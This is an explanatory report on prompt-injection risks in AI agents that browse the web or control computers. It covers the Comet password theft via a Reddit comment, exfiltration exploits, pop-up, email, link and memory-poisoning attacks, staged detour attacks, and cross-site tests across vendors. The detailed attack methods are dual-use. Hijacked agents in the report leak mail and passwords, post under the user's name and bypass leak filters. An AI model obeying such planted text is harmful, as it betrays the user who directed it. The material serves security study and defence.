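# Prompt injection and abuse risks in AI agents that browse the web or control a computer

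## How AI agents read and act on the web

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes in words or images and produces words. An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop with tools. The model reads something, chooses an action, gets the result and chooses again until it has finished the task. Many agents write code or answer customers' questions, but this report covers agents that use the web and the computer much as a person would. They open pages, read email, fill in forms, click, buy things and send messages for someone who typed a sentence or two and may no longer be watching.

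The developer writes an agent's standing instructions and the user sets its task, but strangers write most of what the agent reads. An agent that books a table will read the restaurant's page, the reviews and perhaps an advertisement, and anyone who can write in one of those places can add text that the model will read. If the model treats that text as an instruction, that person can direct what the agent does in the user's browser. Content that neither the user nor the developer wrote is called untrusted content.

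Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, points out that a plain chatbot takes one input and gives one output, so a developer can inspect both. An agent also keeps a record from one step to the next, makes plans, and uses browsers, file systems and payment services. According to Chu, every such addition that makes the agent more useful also gives an attacker a new place to attack.

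### The loop, step by step

OpenAI's guide for developers gives a small example in which a made-up web page shows that parcel order 1042 is ready and has a control labelled "Show pickup details". The developer's program sends the model a list of tools it may use and a request to take a screenshot, open that control, and report the locker and pickup code.

The model can act on the page only by producing output for other software to carry out. Its first output is a short structured message requesting a screenshot. Ordinary software, which OpenAI calls the driver, takes the screenshot and returns it. The model processes the image and outputs a second message, requesting a left click at a pair of coordinates. The driver checks that the point lies inside the control, the only place the exercise permits a click, and then clicks. The page expands to show locker 18 and code 6249. The driver returns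 another screenshot, and the model writes its answer without requesting another tool, which ends the loop. The script would otherwise have stopped the loop after six requests to the model.

The mechanism is the same for an airline site or an inbox as for the parcel page, and it differs little between vendors. Microsoft describes its version as a cycle of screenshot, action and screenshot. In Google's version, the developer's program sends the model the prompt and a current screenshot, and receives an instruction to click, scroll or press a key. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, the company's Claude models can choose from 17 actions for controlling a screen, including typing, dragging, waiting and zooming in on small print.

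An agent can take several actions in one pass through the loop. Claude may return a batch of actions, such as clicking, typing and taking a screenshot, which the program runs in order, stopping at the first failure. Because a batch can complete a multistep action within a single turn, Anthropic advises developers who want a human to confirm important steps to place the check before each action, not just before each batch. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends that the model write a short script to operate the mouse or the browser, so a single call may contain loops and conditions.

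An agent can also receive a page as text. In a second OpenAI example, the task is to fill in a visitor badge, and the driver returns the page's text and a list of its controls, consisting of a text box labelled "Name" and a button labelled "Create badge". The model types into the box by naming it, without using coordinates. For work on websites, Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* describes a tool that supplies the page's structure alongside the screenshot. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains a newer method, a proposed web standard called WebMCP, which lets a website offer the agent ready-made tools for searching or editing. The site's owner then supplies some of the agent's tools as well as the page.

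A screenshot captures whatever the tab shows, including a bank balance the user had forgotten was there. Extracted text can include words that no human visitor would notice.

### Why the request and the page arrive together

At each step, the model receives a single input containing the developer's instructions, the user's request, the model's own earlier messages, and the pages or screenshots so far, one after another. Anthropic's sample program, for example, keeps one list of messages, adds each new result to the end, and sends the whole list every time. So a sentence from the first page the agent opened is still in the input when the model picks its last action.

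Anthropic's format gives every message one of two roles, "user" or "assistant", where the assistant is the model. The person's request arrives in a user message. Each screenshot also arrives in a new user message, inside a block that the program marks as a tool result. When a developer puts an instruction and a screenshot in the same message, Anthropic recommends putting the instruction first because this makes the model's clicks more accurate. If the agent has to log in, Anthropic suggests in the same documentation that the developer put the username and password in the prompt between tags, but warns that an attack could do more harm once the agent is logged in. The password is then in the same input as the pages the agent opens afterwards.

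OpenAI's format separates tool output from user messages a little more, because it returns the output as its own type of item. Both formats give the model only a cue about where a piece of text came from. No ordinary software stops text on a web page from influencing the model's next action unless the developer adds some, as OpenAI did with the driver that refused every click but one.

Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content, even when they conflict with the user's instructions. OpenAI's guide says, "Page content can influence the model." Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card*, which covers an older model, says that the model may rely on unreliable information "and instructions from the screen" when pursuing the user's goal. Whether better training could make the cue binding is disputed.

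### Four kinds of product

What a hijacked agent can do depends heavily on whose accounts it is using. When someone signs in to a website, the site stores a small file called a cookie in the browser, and the browser sends it back with every later request. Software that controls the browser can therefore act as that person without the password. Products that work in the user's own browser or desktop start with access to every account the user is already signed in to there, while products that use a separate browser start with none and gain access as the user signs in.

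**Browser extensions** belong to the first group. Anthropic ran Claude in Chrome as a pilot in 2025 and now offers it on every paid plan. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the extension reads the page, types, follows links and fills in forms with the user's existing logins, and can now act without asking for approval each time if a classifier (a second model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) passes the action. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* describes an equivalent Chrome plugin that lets ChatGPT read an internal company dashboard or complete a form on a site where the user is already signed in.

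**AI browsers** are web browsers with a built-in agent. The best known was ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI launched in October 2025 for macOS only. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set August 9, 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working. OpenAI moved the agent's functions into the ChatGPT desktop app and the Chrome extension. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) called the move a reshuffle more than a retreat, and named Perplexity's Comet among the rival AI browsers still on the market that July. Security findings about Atlas therefore concern a discontinued program, but companies still offer agents that work in the browser.

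The ChatGPT desktop app now has a built-in browser that keeps its own cookies and history. It does not use the user's Chrome profile, as OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* explains, and a task that needs existing logins has to go through the extension. Anthropic's desktop app also has its own browser, but when it first opens, it offers to import cookies from the user's regular browser. According to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*, every site on the import list is selected by default, with banks, email and sign-in providers labelled and placed at the top. The labels warn careful users, but a user who hastily accepts the full list copies all of those sessions across and loses most of the benefit of a separate browser.

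**Cloud browsers** run on the vendor's machines. ChatGPT's version, available on most paid plans, keeps working after the user closes their laptop, and ChatGPT chooses when to use it. It has no access to the tabs, saved passwords or cookies on the user's own device. When a task needs an account, the user types the credentials into a secure form that the model cannot read, but later tasks can use the resulting session until it expires. The agent therefore gains access to more accounts as the user signs in to them. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* lists prompt injection, phishing and unintended actions among the risks the company tests for, and says its safeguards do not eliminate every risk. Developers who want to build a similar service can rent hosted browsers from firms such as Browserbase.

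**Control of the whole desktop** gives an agent the broadest access. Anthropic released this feature to paying customers as a preview on March 23, 2026 (Anthropic, *Put Claude to work on your computer*, 2026), and it now runs in beta on macOS and Windows. Claude first tries direct connections to services such as Gmail or Slack, then the browser, and controls the screen last. When it controls the screen, it works in the user's real applications. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* says there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications", a sandbox being a sealed-off environment that contains mistakes. Anthropic's developer documentation, by contrast, requires a sandboxed machine. Instead of using a sandbox, the consumer product asks permission for each application, blocks some by default (trading platforms, for instance), and scans for signs of an attack.

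ChatGPT has a comparable plugin for desktop apps, which can search a spreadsheet for overspent budget lines or start a playlist in Spotify. Google sells screen control to developers. It released a separate model for it in October 2025 and has since built it into a general-purpose model, as The Next Web's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see and control your screen* reported.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

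The term "prompt injection" is older than any of these products. In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu, of the security company Preamble, reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection". The same month a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3 might be vulnerable to something like SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program runs them. The user called this "prompt-injection". The programmer Simon Willison came up with the term independently that September and made it popular.

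Prompt injection is the use of text or images to make a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. In the direct form, the attacker types into the application, which *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks* (Borah, 2026) describes as entering a malicious instruction in the chat box. The standard example is a translation service whose developer prompts the model to translate whatever follows into French. A visitor enters a sentence telling the model to write something else instead, and it does. This harms the developer, but the damage is often no worse than embarrassment.

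In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for*, by Kai Greshake and five colleagues, described indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places hostile instructions in material that an application fetches for itself, such as a web page. The paper demonstrated attacks on systems that included GPT-4 and OpenAI's programming model Codex. The attacker only has to publish something that an agent will read, and doesn't need access to the application or knowledge of who is using it. The victim is now the user. Anthropic gives the example of a person who asks Claude to draft replies to some emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the rest of the mailbox to the attacker.

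A jailbreak differs from prompt injection, although people often confuse the two. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user whose request for a phishing email is refused might ask again and say it is for a staff training course. No third party is involved, and the user gets what they wanted. Forwarding a user's mailbox to an attacker needs no jailbreak, because forwarding email is an ordinary task for an agent. It is an attack because the instruction came from someone other than the user.

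### Three routes to harm

An agent can do damage when an outsider hijacks it, when its user directs it to harm someone, or when it does something nobody asked for.

Most research on agent security deals with hijacking through indirect prompt injection. Misuse by the user tends to be studied separately. Chu's survey excludes malware writing and phishing automation by humans, on the grounds that other research covers them. Terms also vary. Google's model card classes prompt injection as "adversarial misuse", although the person misusing the model in that case is not its user. Distinguishing hijacking from misuse by the user is useful because the defences differ. Checking each action against the user's request may well stop a hijacker but won't stop a user who requested the harm.

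Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. Anthropic's documentation notes that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking the result. Its help pages describe a case in which Claude, permitted to use only the email program, clicks a link in a message and inadvertently opens Chrome, which the user never approved. Anthropic can keep the Chrome window out of Claude's view but cannot stop it from opening. Under Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, users remain responsible for whatever the agent does in the browser on their behalf, including purchases and sent messages. The wording leaves unclear whether a purchase triggered by a stranger's hidden text counts as being made on the user's behalf.

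Hijacking is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker achieves their goal. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In its latest tests of Claude in Chrome, Anthropic reports rates only for attacks that reached the model, because an agent sometimes never encounters the hostile text. The older Claude Opus 4.5 encountered fewer of the attacks than newer models did, but those it encountered succeeded at the highest rate. Counting every planted attack would have made it look more secure than it was.

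## How hostile content takes over an agent

### The Comet disclosure of August 2025

On August 20, 2025, the browser maker Brave published details of an attack on Comet, the AI browser from the search company Perplexity. Brave was a competitor and had examined Comet for comparison while building a similar agent for its own browser. But *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, sets out every step of the attack and includes a dated record of their dealings with Perplexity.

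In the demonstration, a user opens a Reddit thread and clicks Comet's button for summarising the page. One comment in the thread contains instructions behind a spoiler tag, which blanks out text until a reader clicks on it. Comet passed part of the page to its model without marking which words came from the user and which from the page. The agent then did the following:

1. It opened the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
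2. It went to Perplexity's login page through a variant spelling of the web address, which the browser treats as a different site, and asked to log in with that email address. Perplexity sent a one-time password to the user's inbox.
3. It opened Gmail, where the user already had a session, and read the password.
4. It replied to the Reddit comment with the email address and the password, where the attacker could read both.

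The attacker could now take over the user's Perplexity account, although the user had done nothing since clicking the button. The demonstration involved only one account, but the agent had the same access to any bank, company system or cloud storage the user was logged in to in that browser.

Browsers have long enforced a same-origin policy, which stops code from one website from reading another website's data, so a script on Reddit could not open a visitor's Gmail. But the comment contained no code, and the policy does not cover what the agent did, which was to go to Gmail as the user would have, in a browser where the user was logged in. Chaikin and Sahib call such protections "effectively useless" here.

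Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on July 25. Perplexity acknowledged it two days later and put in a fix, but a retest the next day showed that the fix was incomplete. By August 13 the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published an article about it a week later. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again and added a note to the article. Perplexity's head of communications said the company had fixed the flaw, according to PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection*. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* describes a filter that Perplexity later developed to detect attacks in web pages.

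Perplexity had already seen attacks with a similar outcome. Before launching Comet, it hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the browser, and the audit in April 2025 produced several working exploits. In each, a user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and the agent sent the user's Gmail to the attacker's server. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) quotes Perplexity's security lead saying the work helped close these gaps before launch. Three months after the audit, Brave got into Gmail by another route. Perplexity had probably blocked the exploits it knew about but remained vulnerable to new ones.

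### Text on the page

A website's owner can put instructions anywhere on the site. Visitors don't see white text on a white background or comments in the page's source code, but an agent may read both. The instructions often don't need to be hidden, since people tend to ask for summaries of pages they haven't read.

The Trail of Bits exploits show how such text can work without telling the agent to abandon its task, by making the theft of the user's mail look like a step in producing a summary. In one, the auditors built a fake anti-abuse check that required the agent to visit a second page and copy out the text. The second page redirected the browser to Gmail, so the agent copied and submitted the user's mail. In another, they split an article into fragments for the agent to collect and reassemble. One fragment's address led to Gmail, and the agent put what it found there into the next web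 address it opened, which sent the text out.

One version included a fake system warning with three accidental spelling mistakes. When the auditors corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. The effect of such a small change is hard to predict, so one failed attack is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

The way a developer assembles the model's input can make an agent easier to hijack. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025) found that Browser Use, an open-source agent, placed the page's HTML at the end of the prompt. Language models tend to give extra weight to the beginning and end of a prompt, so an attacker's text on the page was likely to have more influence there. The agent's standing instructions also contained no warning about hostile content.

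Instructions aimed at agents already appear on ordinary websites. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes Perplexity researchers, started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. A classifier and a list of suspicious phrases picked out about 1.1 million of them. Three AI models then voted on each page and found that 58,036, or 5.3%, contained an instruction that tried to divert an agent from its task. That rate doesn't apply to the web as a whole, because the pages were selected for looking suspicious. In about a quarter of the final collection, the injected text shared no language with the page around it. Usually it was English on a page in another language, which a model can follow even if it might puzzle a human visitor.

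Chen and colleagues found that injections replayed word for word against agents succeeded in only a few percent of tasks, but rewriting the injections raised the rate sharply. They also found that some models could identify an injection when asked to look for one, yet followed the same injection while carrying out a task.

### Comments and reviews

An attacker can plant instructions on someone else's site if it accepts comments, reviews or advertisements. The user sees at most an odd remark below an article. To test this, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) built a travel site called City-Explorer for *Mind the Web* and posted hostile comments and images on it, as any visitor with an account could. They then asked four agents to do ordinary tasks such as summarising the page.

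The planted comments were written to look like help with the agent's task. A typical one was a fake notice that the page was out of date and that a better version existed elsewhere. Shapira and colleagues call this task-aligned injection, and it seems to work partly because many defences look for commands. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI ran on remote machines, was less likely to warn the user or ask for confirmation when the planted text was phrased as a recommendation than when it was phrased as an order.

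The user's wording also affected whether the agent asked for confirmation. When a user asked Operator for a summary, said they were going for coffee and told it to handle everything "end-to-end", it posted an embarrassing comment under the user's name without asking. The researchers found it much harder to make Operator do this without that phrase.

Most of the results are single demonstrations. To measure success rates, the team ran Browser Use with several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, making 20 attempts for each combination of attack and model. Attacks that stopped the task or sent the agent to another site succeeded 90–100% of the time, and attacks that stole files or posted on social media succeeded 80–100% of the time. The researchers owned the test site and sometimes rephrased an attack to suit a model. Their figures therefore show what a prepared attacker could do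 to lightly defended software in 2025, not the risk of ordinary browsing.

### Email, chat messages and pop-ups

An attacker who uses email needs only the victim's address. The user sees one more message in the inbox, or never sees it because the agent reads it first. Chat messages work the same way. Advertisers and sellers with their own shop pages can use pop-ups, but these are conspicuous, so the attack depends on the user not watching.

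The earliest work on pop-up attacks, by Zhang and colleagues (2024), tested agents that read the screen. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) criticises that work because it measured only whether the agent clicked, and because high success depended on the attacker having inside knowledge of the interface. *VPI-Bench* aims to follow the attack through to the damage, using 306 test cases on working replicas of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email program. In each case, the user requests something harmless, such as finding the cheapest pair of glasses, while a pop-up, chat message or email contains instructions to do something else, such as finding a file with bank details and copying them into a form.

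The benchmark counts an attack as attempted if the agent begins the attacker's task and as successful if the agent finishes it. Three language models judged every run, and their majority verdict agreed with human judges on 98% of attempts and 95% of successes. The table gives success rates, in percent, for four of the eight agents, averaged over three runs.

| Agent tested by Cao and colleagues | Amazon pop-up | Booking.com pop-up | BBC pop-up | Messenger | Email |
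|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use with GPT-5 | 96.5 | 84.2 | 96.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| Browser Use with Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 96.5 | 16.7 | 36.7 |
| Anthropic computer use with Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 46.2 | 37.2 |
| Anthropic computer use with Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 51.3 | 44.9 |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 fell for every Amazon pop-up in one framework and fewer than a third in the other. Cao and colleagues attribute the lower rate to Anthropic's safety training and the extra defences in its framework. But training can't easily explain a gap between two agents that use the same model, and the test cases also differed between frameworks, so the cause remains uncertain. Sonnet 3.7 did worse than the older Sonnet 3.5 on all three pop-up sites. All the models tested are now more than a year old.

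On email, an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when the user asked it to reply to messages, and in 16.67% when the user asked only for a summary. An agent that is already sending messages has less reason to treat one more as out of place. Cao and colleagues offer a similar explanation for Claude's caution on the BBC site, where a pop-up about the user's files had little to do with the task of summarising the news. But a poor fit with the task didn't protect every agent. GPT-5 in Browser Use followed 96.5% of the BBC pop-ups.

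Whether the hostile message came first or last in the inbox had no consistent effect. Adding a warning to the agent's standing instructions lowered the rates for some agents and sites and raised them for others. The two Claude models running in Anthropic's framework recognised the attack in fewer than 16% of the email cases.

Attackers can use calendar invitations in a similar way, because the sender writes the title and notes, and an agent planning the user's week will read them. VPI-Bench has no calendar cases. Attackers can also use shared documents. Sadek (2025), writing for a security vendor in *Perplexing*, reported that attackers could use hidden prompts to make Comet display phishing links, and could embed malicious content in Google Workspace files.

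### Images and screenshots

An agent that works from screenshots also reads the words inside pictures. Anyone who can post a picture or buy an advertisement can therefore send it text, while the user sees only a picture. Shapira and colleagues put text in an image on City-Explorer suggesting that reloading the page would show more content. OpenOperator, an agent that runs in a remote browser, kept reloading the page for several minutes and then crashed.

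Injected text can work even when people cannot read it. After its Reddit demonstration, Brave's security team reported "unseeable" injections in screenshots that affected Comet and other AI browsers, and Willison (2025) quotes the team's conclusion that the problem is systemic. In another technique, WebInject, the attacker calculates changes to a page's pixels that push the agent towards a chosen action. Cao and colleagues note that WebInject covers only single steps on the screen, so it does not cover the multistep theft in the Comet case.

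### Crafted links

Some AI browsers accept a prompt from the text of a web address, so an attacker can give the agent instructions by persuading the user to click what looks like an ordinary link. LayerX, an Israeli security firm, used this method against Perplexity's Comet browser in an attack it called CometJacking. *Why AI Browsers Like Perplexity's Comet Could Make the Web Riskier* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that one click was enough for Comet to collect data from the user's email and calendar and send it to a server LayerX controlled. LayerX got past Comet's safeguard against data theft by having the agent disguise the data first.

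Comet treated the words in the link as the user's own request, whereas the hostile text in the Reddit attack was part of the page content. A developer could separate page content from user instructions perfectly and still be exposed to the link attack, because the attacker's text would arrive as part of the user's instructions.

According to LayerX, when it reported the flaw, Perplexity replied that it "could not identify any security impact". Perplexity told Perrigo that the report was poorly worded and that LayerX hadn't answered requests for clarification. It said it had later found and patched the flaw itself, and that nobody had exploited it.

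### Stored memory

Many agents keep notes between sessions, such as a user's preferences or a summary of earlier work. An attacker who gets text into those notes no longer needs the user to visit a hostile page. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) calls this memory poisoning and describes a variant in which the planted text does nothing until a particular condition triggers it.

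The same people who can write on a page or send a message can place such content, because the agent has to read text before it can store it. Unlike in an immediate attack, the user may have closed the page days before the agent acts, and nothing on the screen explains the agent's behaviour. Most tests are badly suited to catching these delayed attacks. VPI-Bench, for instance, resets the agent's environment between cases, which removes any attack that would take effect in a later case.

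### Diverting an agent in the middle of a task

Many older injections tell the agent to drop the user's task and pursue the attacker's. But a long hostile task often fails partway, and the user may become suspicious if their own task is left unfinished. In *WebTrap*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that avoids both problems. The agent interrupts the user's task, does what the attacker wants, then returns to the user's task and finishes it.

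The team began with a pilot of 20 runs per setting. When a single instruction on one page told the agent to take a one-step detour, it did so and returned in more than half the runs. It followed multi-step detours less often, and in only 40% of runs in the more complex setting. The team therefore split the attack into three pieces of text along the agent's path, each directing it to make a short move. The first looks like a navigation hint and reveals nothing. The second presents an extra task as one the agent must finish before continuing. The third, placed next to the entrance to a restricted area, tells the agent to take the harmful action and then return to the user's task.

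The attacker in this scenario can write on three pages and knows roughly what kind of job the agent is doing, but not the exact request or the model. The researchers ran the attack on simulated websites, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the main target. On the longest tasks with attacker goals set on GitLab, a code-hosting service, the agent completed the attacker's goal in 66.67% of single runs, against 58.33% for the best older attack. The published percentages imply 24 tasks, so the difference is only two runs. With goals set on Reddit, the gap was much wider, at 77.78% against 16.67% for the same older attack.

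Liu and colleagues' more telling measure is dual-goal success, which counts a run only if the agent leaves the user's area, completes the attacker's goal, returns and then completes the user's task. Across three runs of every long task, 47.62% of runs met that standard, compared with 17.46% for the best older attack. A user who checked only the final answer would have seen no sign of trouble in almost half the runs.

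To find out why the stages help, the team gave the agent artificial histories of different lengths and asked what it would do next. With longer histories, the agent was more likely to continue on its current path even when that path was wrong, and it more often judged a correct path to be wrong. The first two pieces of text exploit the tendency to continue, and the third arrives when the agent is least sure of its path. Removing any one of the three cut the attack's success rate on the long GitLab tasks by 29 to 54 percentage points.

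A warning in the agent's standing instructions reduced the attack's success on those tasks from 66.67% to 29.17%, and filters that deleted suspicious passages reduced it to 4.17%. Both made the agent fail more of the user's tasks. In a second set of tests, with folders instead of web pages, the filters stopped the attack but also stopped the agent from completing any tasks. Each of seven other models took a step towards the attacker's goal in at least 29.17% of runs, but the commercial ones were small and cheap, such as GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

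Software work carries a risk similar to the one in the folder tests. An outside contributor to a public code project can propose changes to its files, including the instruction file that coding agents load at the start of every task. Text planted there would act much like poisoned memory.

### What a hijacked agent does

Exfiltration, or sending private data out, is the most thoroughly demonstrated result. Besides the thefts of email from Comet, Shapira and colleagues got Browser Use to open a system file on the user's computer and submit its contents to their server. Do Browser, an agent that runs as an extension in the user's normal browser, revealed an autofilled Facebook password and sent it to the researchers. It also joined a Google Meet call with the camera and microphone on, because the user had previously given that site permission to use them. The agent's stated reason was that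 joining would produce a better summary.

A hijacked agent can also act in the user's name. Do Browser posted a confession of theft on a Twitter test account that the researchers had set up. An attacker who gains access to a logged-in account could instead start a password reset and lock the owner out.

Payments are a plausible target for injection, but the best-known example was a scam that didn't use it. Windows Central's *A perfect trust chain gone rogue* describes a test in which researchers at the security company Guardio told Comet to buy an Apple Watch and led it to a fake Walmart page they had made. The agent added the watch to the cart and used the saved card details. The test involved no hidden instructions, and the agent failed to notice a scam that people usually spot. An injected purchase would also depend on a saved card and the lack of a confirmation step.

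An agent that controls the whole computer can download, change or delete files and run commands. About 72% of the cases in VPI-Bench require that level of access, and more than half of all its cases combine an unauthorised action with a leak. Agents sometimes completed only part of the attacker's task, for example uploading a file without deleting the original, which leaked the file but left the user's copy intact.

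Slanted answers leave less of a trace. When asked to summarise City-Explorer, Operator read a planted note saying that the visible text was only a layout test, and returned a summary about New York City. A commercial version of this could be harder to spot. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a seller who controlled only the text attached to its own product and knew nothing about the user. In that text, the seller instructed the assistant to keep the product in focus, connect it to whatever the assistant knew about the user's needs, and offer help setting it up.

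With GPT-5 as the assistant and six models playing the users, the share of simulated users who chose the seller's product rose from 9.5% to 86.9% in one test environment. In two others it rose from 15.9% to 62.8% and from 27.0% to 60.6%. Most of the persuasion came from the assistant's knowledge of the user. In the first environment, with GPT-5 also playing the user, simulated users chose the product 43.8% of the time when the text merely promoted it, and 79.9% of the time when the assistant was also instructed to connect it to the user's circumstances. Longer sales talk made little difference. Wang and colleagues used only products that met the user's basic requirements, and real shoppers may be harder to convince than simulated ones. The assistant used the user's private information on the seller's behalf without the seller ever receiving it.

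Finally, an attacker can keep an agent from finishing its task. A false error notice can make the agent abandon it, and a promise of more content can trap the agent in a loop. Shapira and colleagues list these attacks, along with misleading answers and redirection to other sites, as working on every type of agent because they require no login, stored password or special permission.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

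The theft in the Comet demonstration required private data in Gmail, untrusted content in the Reddit comment, and a way to send data out, which was the reply. Without access to Gmail, the agent would have had no password to leak. If it had read nothing written by strangers, it would not have received the attacker's instructions. If it had been unable to post or send anything, the password would have stayed in the browser.

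A user might want all three of these abilities within a few minutes. They become dangerous together because the model receives text written by strangers in the same input as the user's mail. Chaikin and Sahib question whether a browser needs to be able to open email and send messages when the user only wants a Reddit thread summarised. Some designers now base their rules on withholding at least one of the three.

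Data leaks are difficult to block in a browser. Opening a web page sends its address to the server that hosts it, so an agent can leak data without posting or emailing anything. The Trail of Bits exploit with the fragments sent the stolen mail out as part of an address. Checking outgoing traffic for recognisable private data can also fail, as it did when LayerX had Comet disguise the data.

The three-part combination explains data theft, but the other results don't require all three parts. The false confession on Twitter required a hostile page and an open account, but no private data. A seller can slant a recommendation without receiving anything from the agent, and the image that crashed OpenOperator only had to be on the page.

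## The same weaknesses across vendors

During 2026, researchers published tests that ran the same attack against products from several companies. Most of the products had similar weaknesses, so the problem is not limited to Perplexity's Comet, the target in many of the attacks described so far. A few resisted the attacks better, mainly because their agents could do less.

### Why a browser keeps its tabs apart

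The Comet attack got around the same-origin policy, which limits what a page from one site can do to a page from another. Suppose someone using an ordinary browser is logged in to bank.com in one tab and has attacker.com open in another. The page at attacker.com can run code, but that code can't read the balance in the other tab, change the bank's page or copy the cookie that keeps the session open. The browser blocks these actions because the two pages have different origins (roughly, the web addresses they came from).

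The policy also applies inside a single tab. A web page can embed a page from another site in a frame, as many do with advertisements. The browser stops code on either page from reading the other.

An agent can carry data across these boundaries without breaking the rule. If the user asks it to compare two tabs, it has to read both. Once the bank's text is in the model's input, the agent can type that text into a form on the attacker's page, and its typing looks much like the user's to the browser.

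### Seven AI browsers in early 2026

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington measured how far agents cross these boundaries. They tested seven products by hand in late January and early February 2026, using the latest stable versions on a Mac. They tested ChatGPT Atlas both with and without Agent Mode, the setting that lets it click and type.

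They put test pages on two domains and filled them with facts about a fictional Alice and the animals she liked. If an agent could name an animal that appeared only in an embedded frame or another tab, it had read that content. They also tested whether each agent would type into a page when they asked it to, and when the instruction came from the page itself.

| Product | Reads frames from another site | Reads tabs from another site | Types when the user asks | Types when the page asks |
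|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, no Agent Mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
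| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Four products could both read a frame from another site and type into a page, which is enough for data theft if an injection succeeds. In the attack that Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe, a hostile page embeds a page from another site and contains a form. The user asks for a summary. The hostile page also contains instructions for the agent to include the embedded content and enter the summary in the form, which then submits itself to the attacker.

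The researchers carried out this theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode. The outer page could steal from the frame, and the reverse also worked. Theft by the frame is more worrying because ads routinely sit inside other sites' pages, while sites that hold private data usually refuse to load in another site's frame or load there without the user's login. The University of Washington compares the attack to an ad on an email site taking information from the user's messages.

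Gemini, Claude and Comet refused the test page's instructions, which Roesner and Kohlbrenner attribute to the models' training. They tried only a very crude injection, in which the user's own prompt told the agent to do what the page instructed, so the study does not measure how often a real attacker would succeed against any of the four products. It does establish that in these products the same-origin policy had become only as strong as the model's resistance to injection.

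OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not include a full end-to-end injection attack. That is a fair objection to any claim about how easily such an attack would succeed against Atlas, but the design problem remains. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers call thoughtful responses. According to the paper, Anthropic, Perplexity and the makers of Firefox had not replied by publication, more than 60 days after the researchers contacted them.

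Some agents had further capabilities that an injection could use. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude in Chrome could read a password the user had typed, even though the screen showed only dots. Claude in Chrome could also run new code inside a page, including inside a frame from another site. The researchers used this to change a background colour. In a second demonstration, they used it to forge a user's action on another site, though without a working prompt injection. Code running inside a page can do almost anything the site's own code can, and the researchers consider the ability to run it the most dangerous capability they found. Claude in Chrome has this ability because Anthropic built it as an extension with permission to access every site.

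Chat history also carried information between sites. Late in the experiments, the researchers asked Comet which animals Alice liked, and it listed seven from pages and conversations in earlier tests. A hostile site could add a false item to such a list without instructing the agent. Roesner and Kohlbrenner give the hypothetical example of a fake bank page with a false telephone number. The agent might recognise the page as fake during the visit, then give out the number weeks later when the user asks how to ring the bank.

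### What the safer designs did differently

Firefox had the most restrictive design. Its agent received a page's content only when the user clicked a "Summarize page" button, which copied the text of the outer page into a prompt visible to the user. The prompt left out embedded frames, and the agent could not type into the page. Hostile text could still corrupt the summary, but an attacker had no obvious way to use it to extract data.

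Copilot in Edge likewise did not seem to detect frames in a page, and responded that it could not control anything on a website. But it was the only agent that read several tabs from different sites without asking the user. Brave's agent could read another tab only if the user added it to the request, and couldn't type at all.

These products were safer because their designers had withheld abilities, but as a result none of the three could fill in a form. In early trials, Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included framed text in its summaries and then stopped, so that limit may have been a behavior OpenAI trained into the model rather than a restriction in the software. The researchers could not always tell from outside which kind of limit they were seeing.

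The ranking also went out of date quickly. Gemini could not type into pages when the researchers began, but an update in late January added this ability. Edge did well in February, but two later demonstrations made its agent act against the user. Gifts from Microsoft, which makes Edge, helped fund the Washington study, though the researchers have published their test pages, so anyone can repeat the work.

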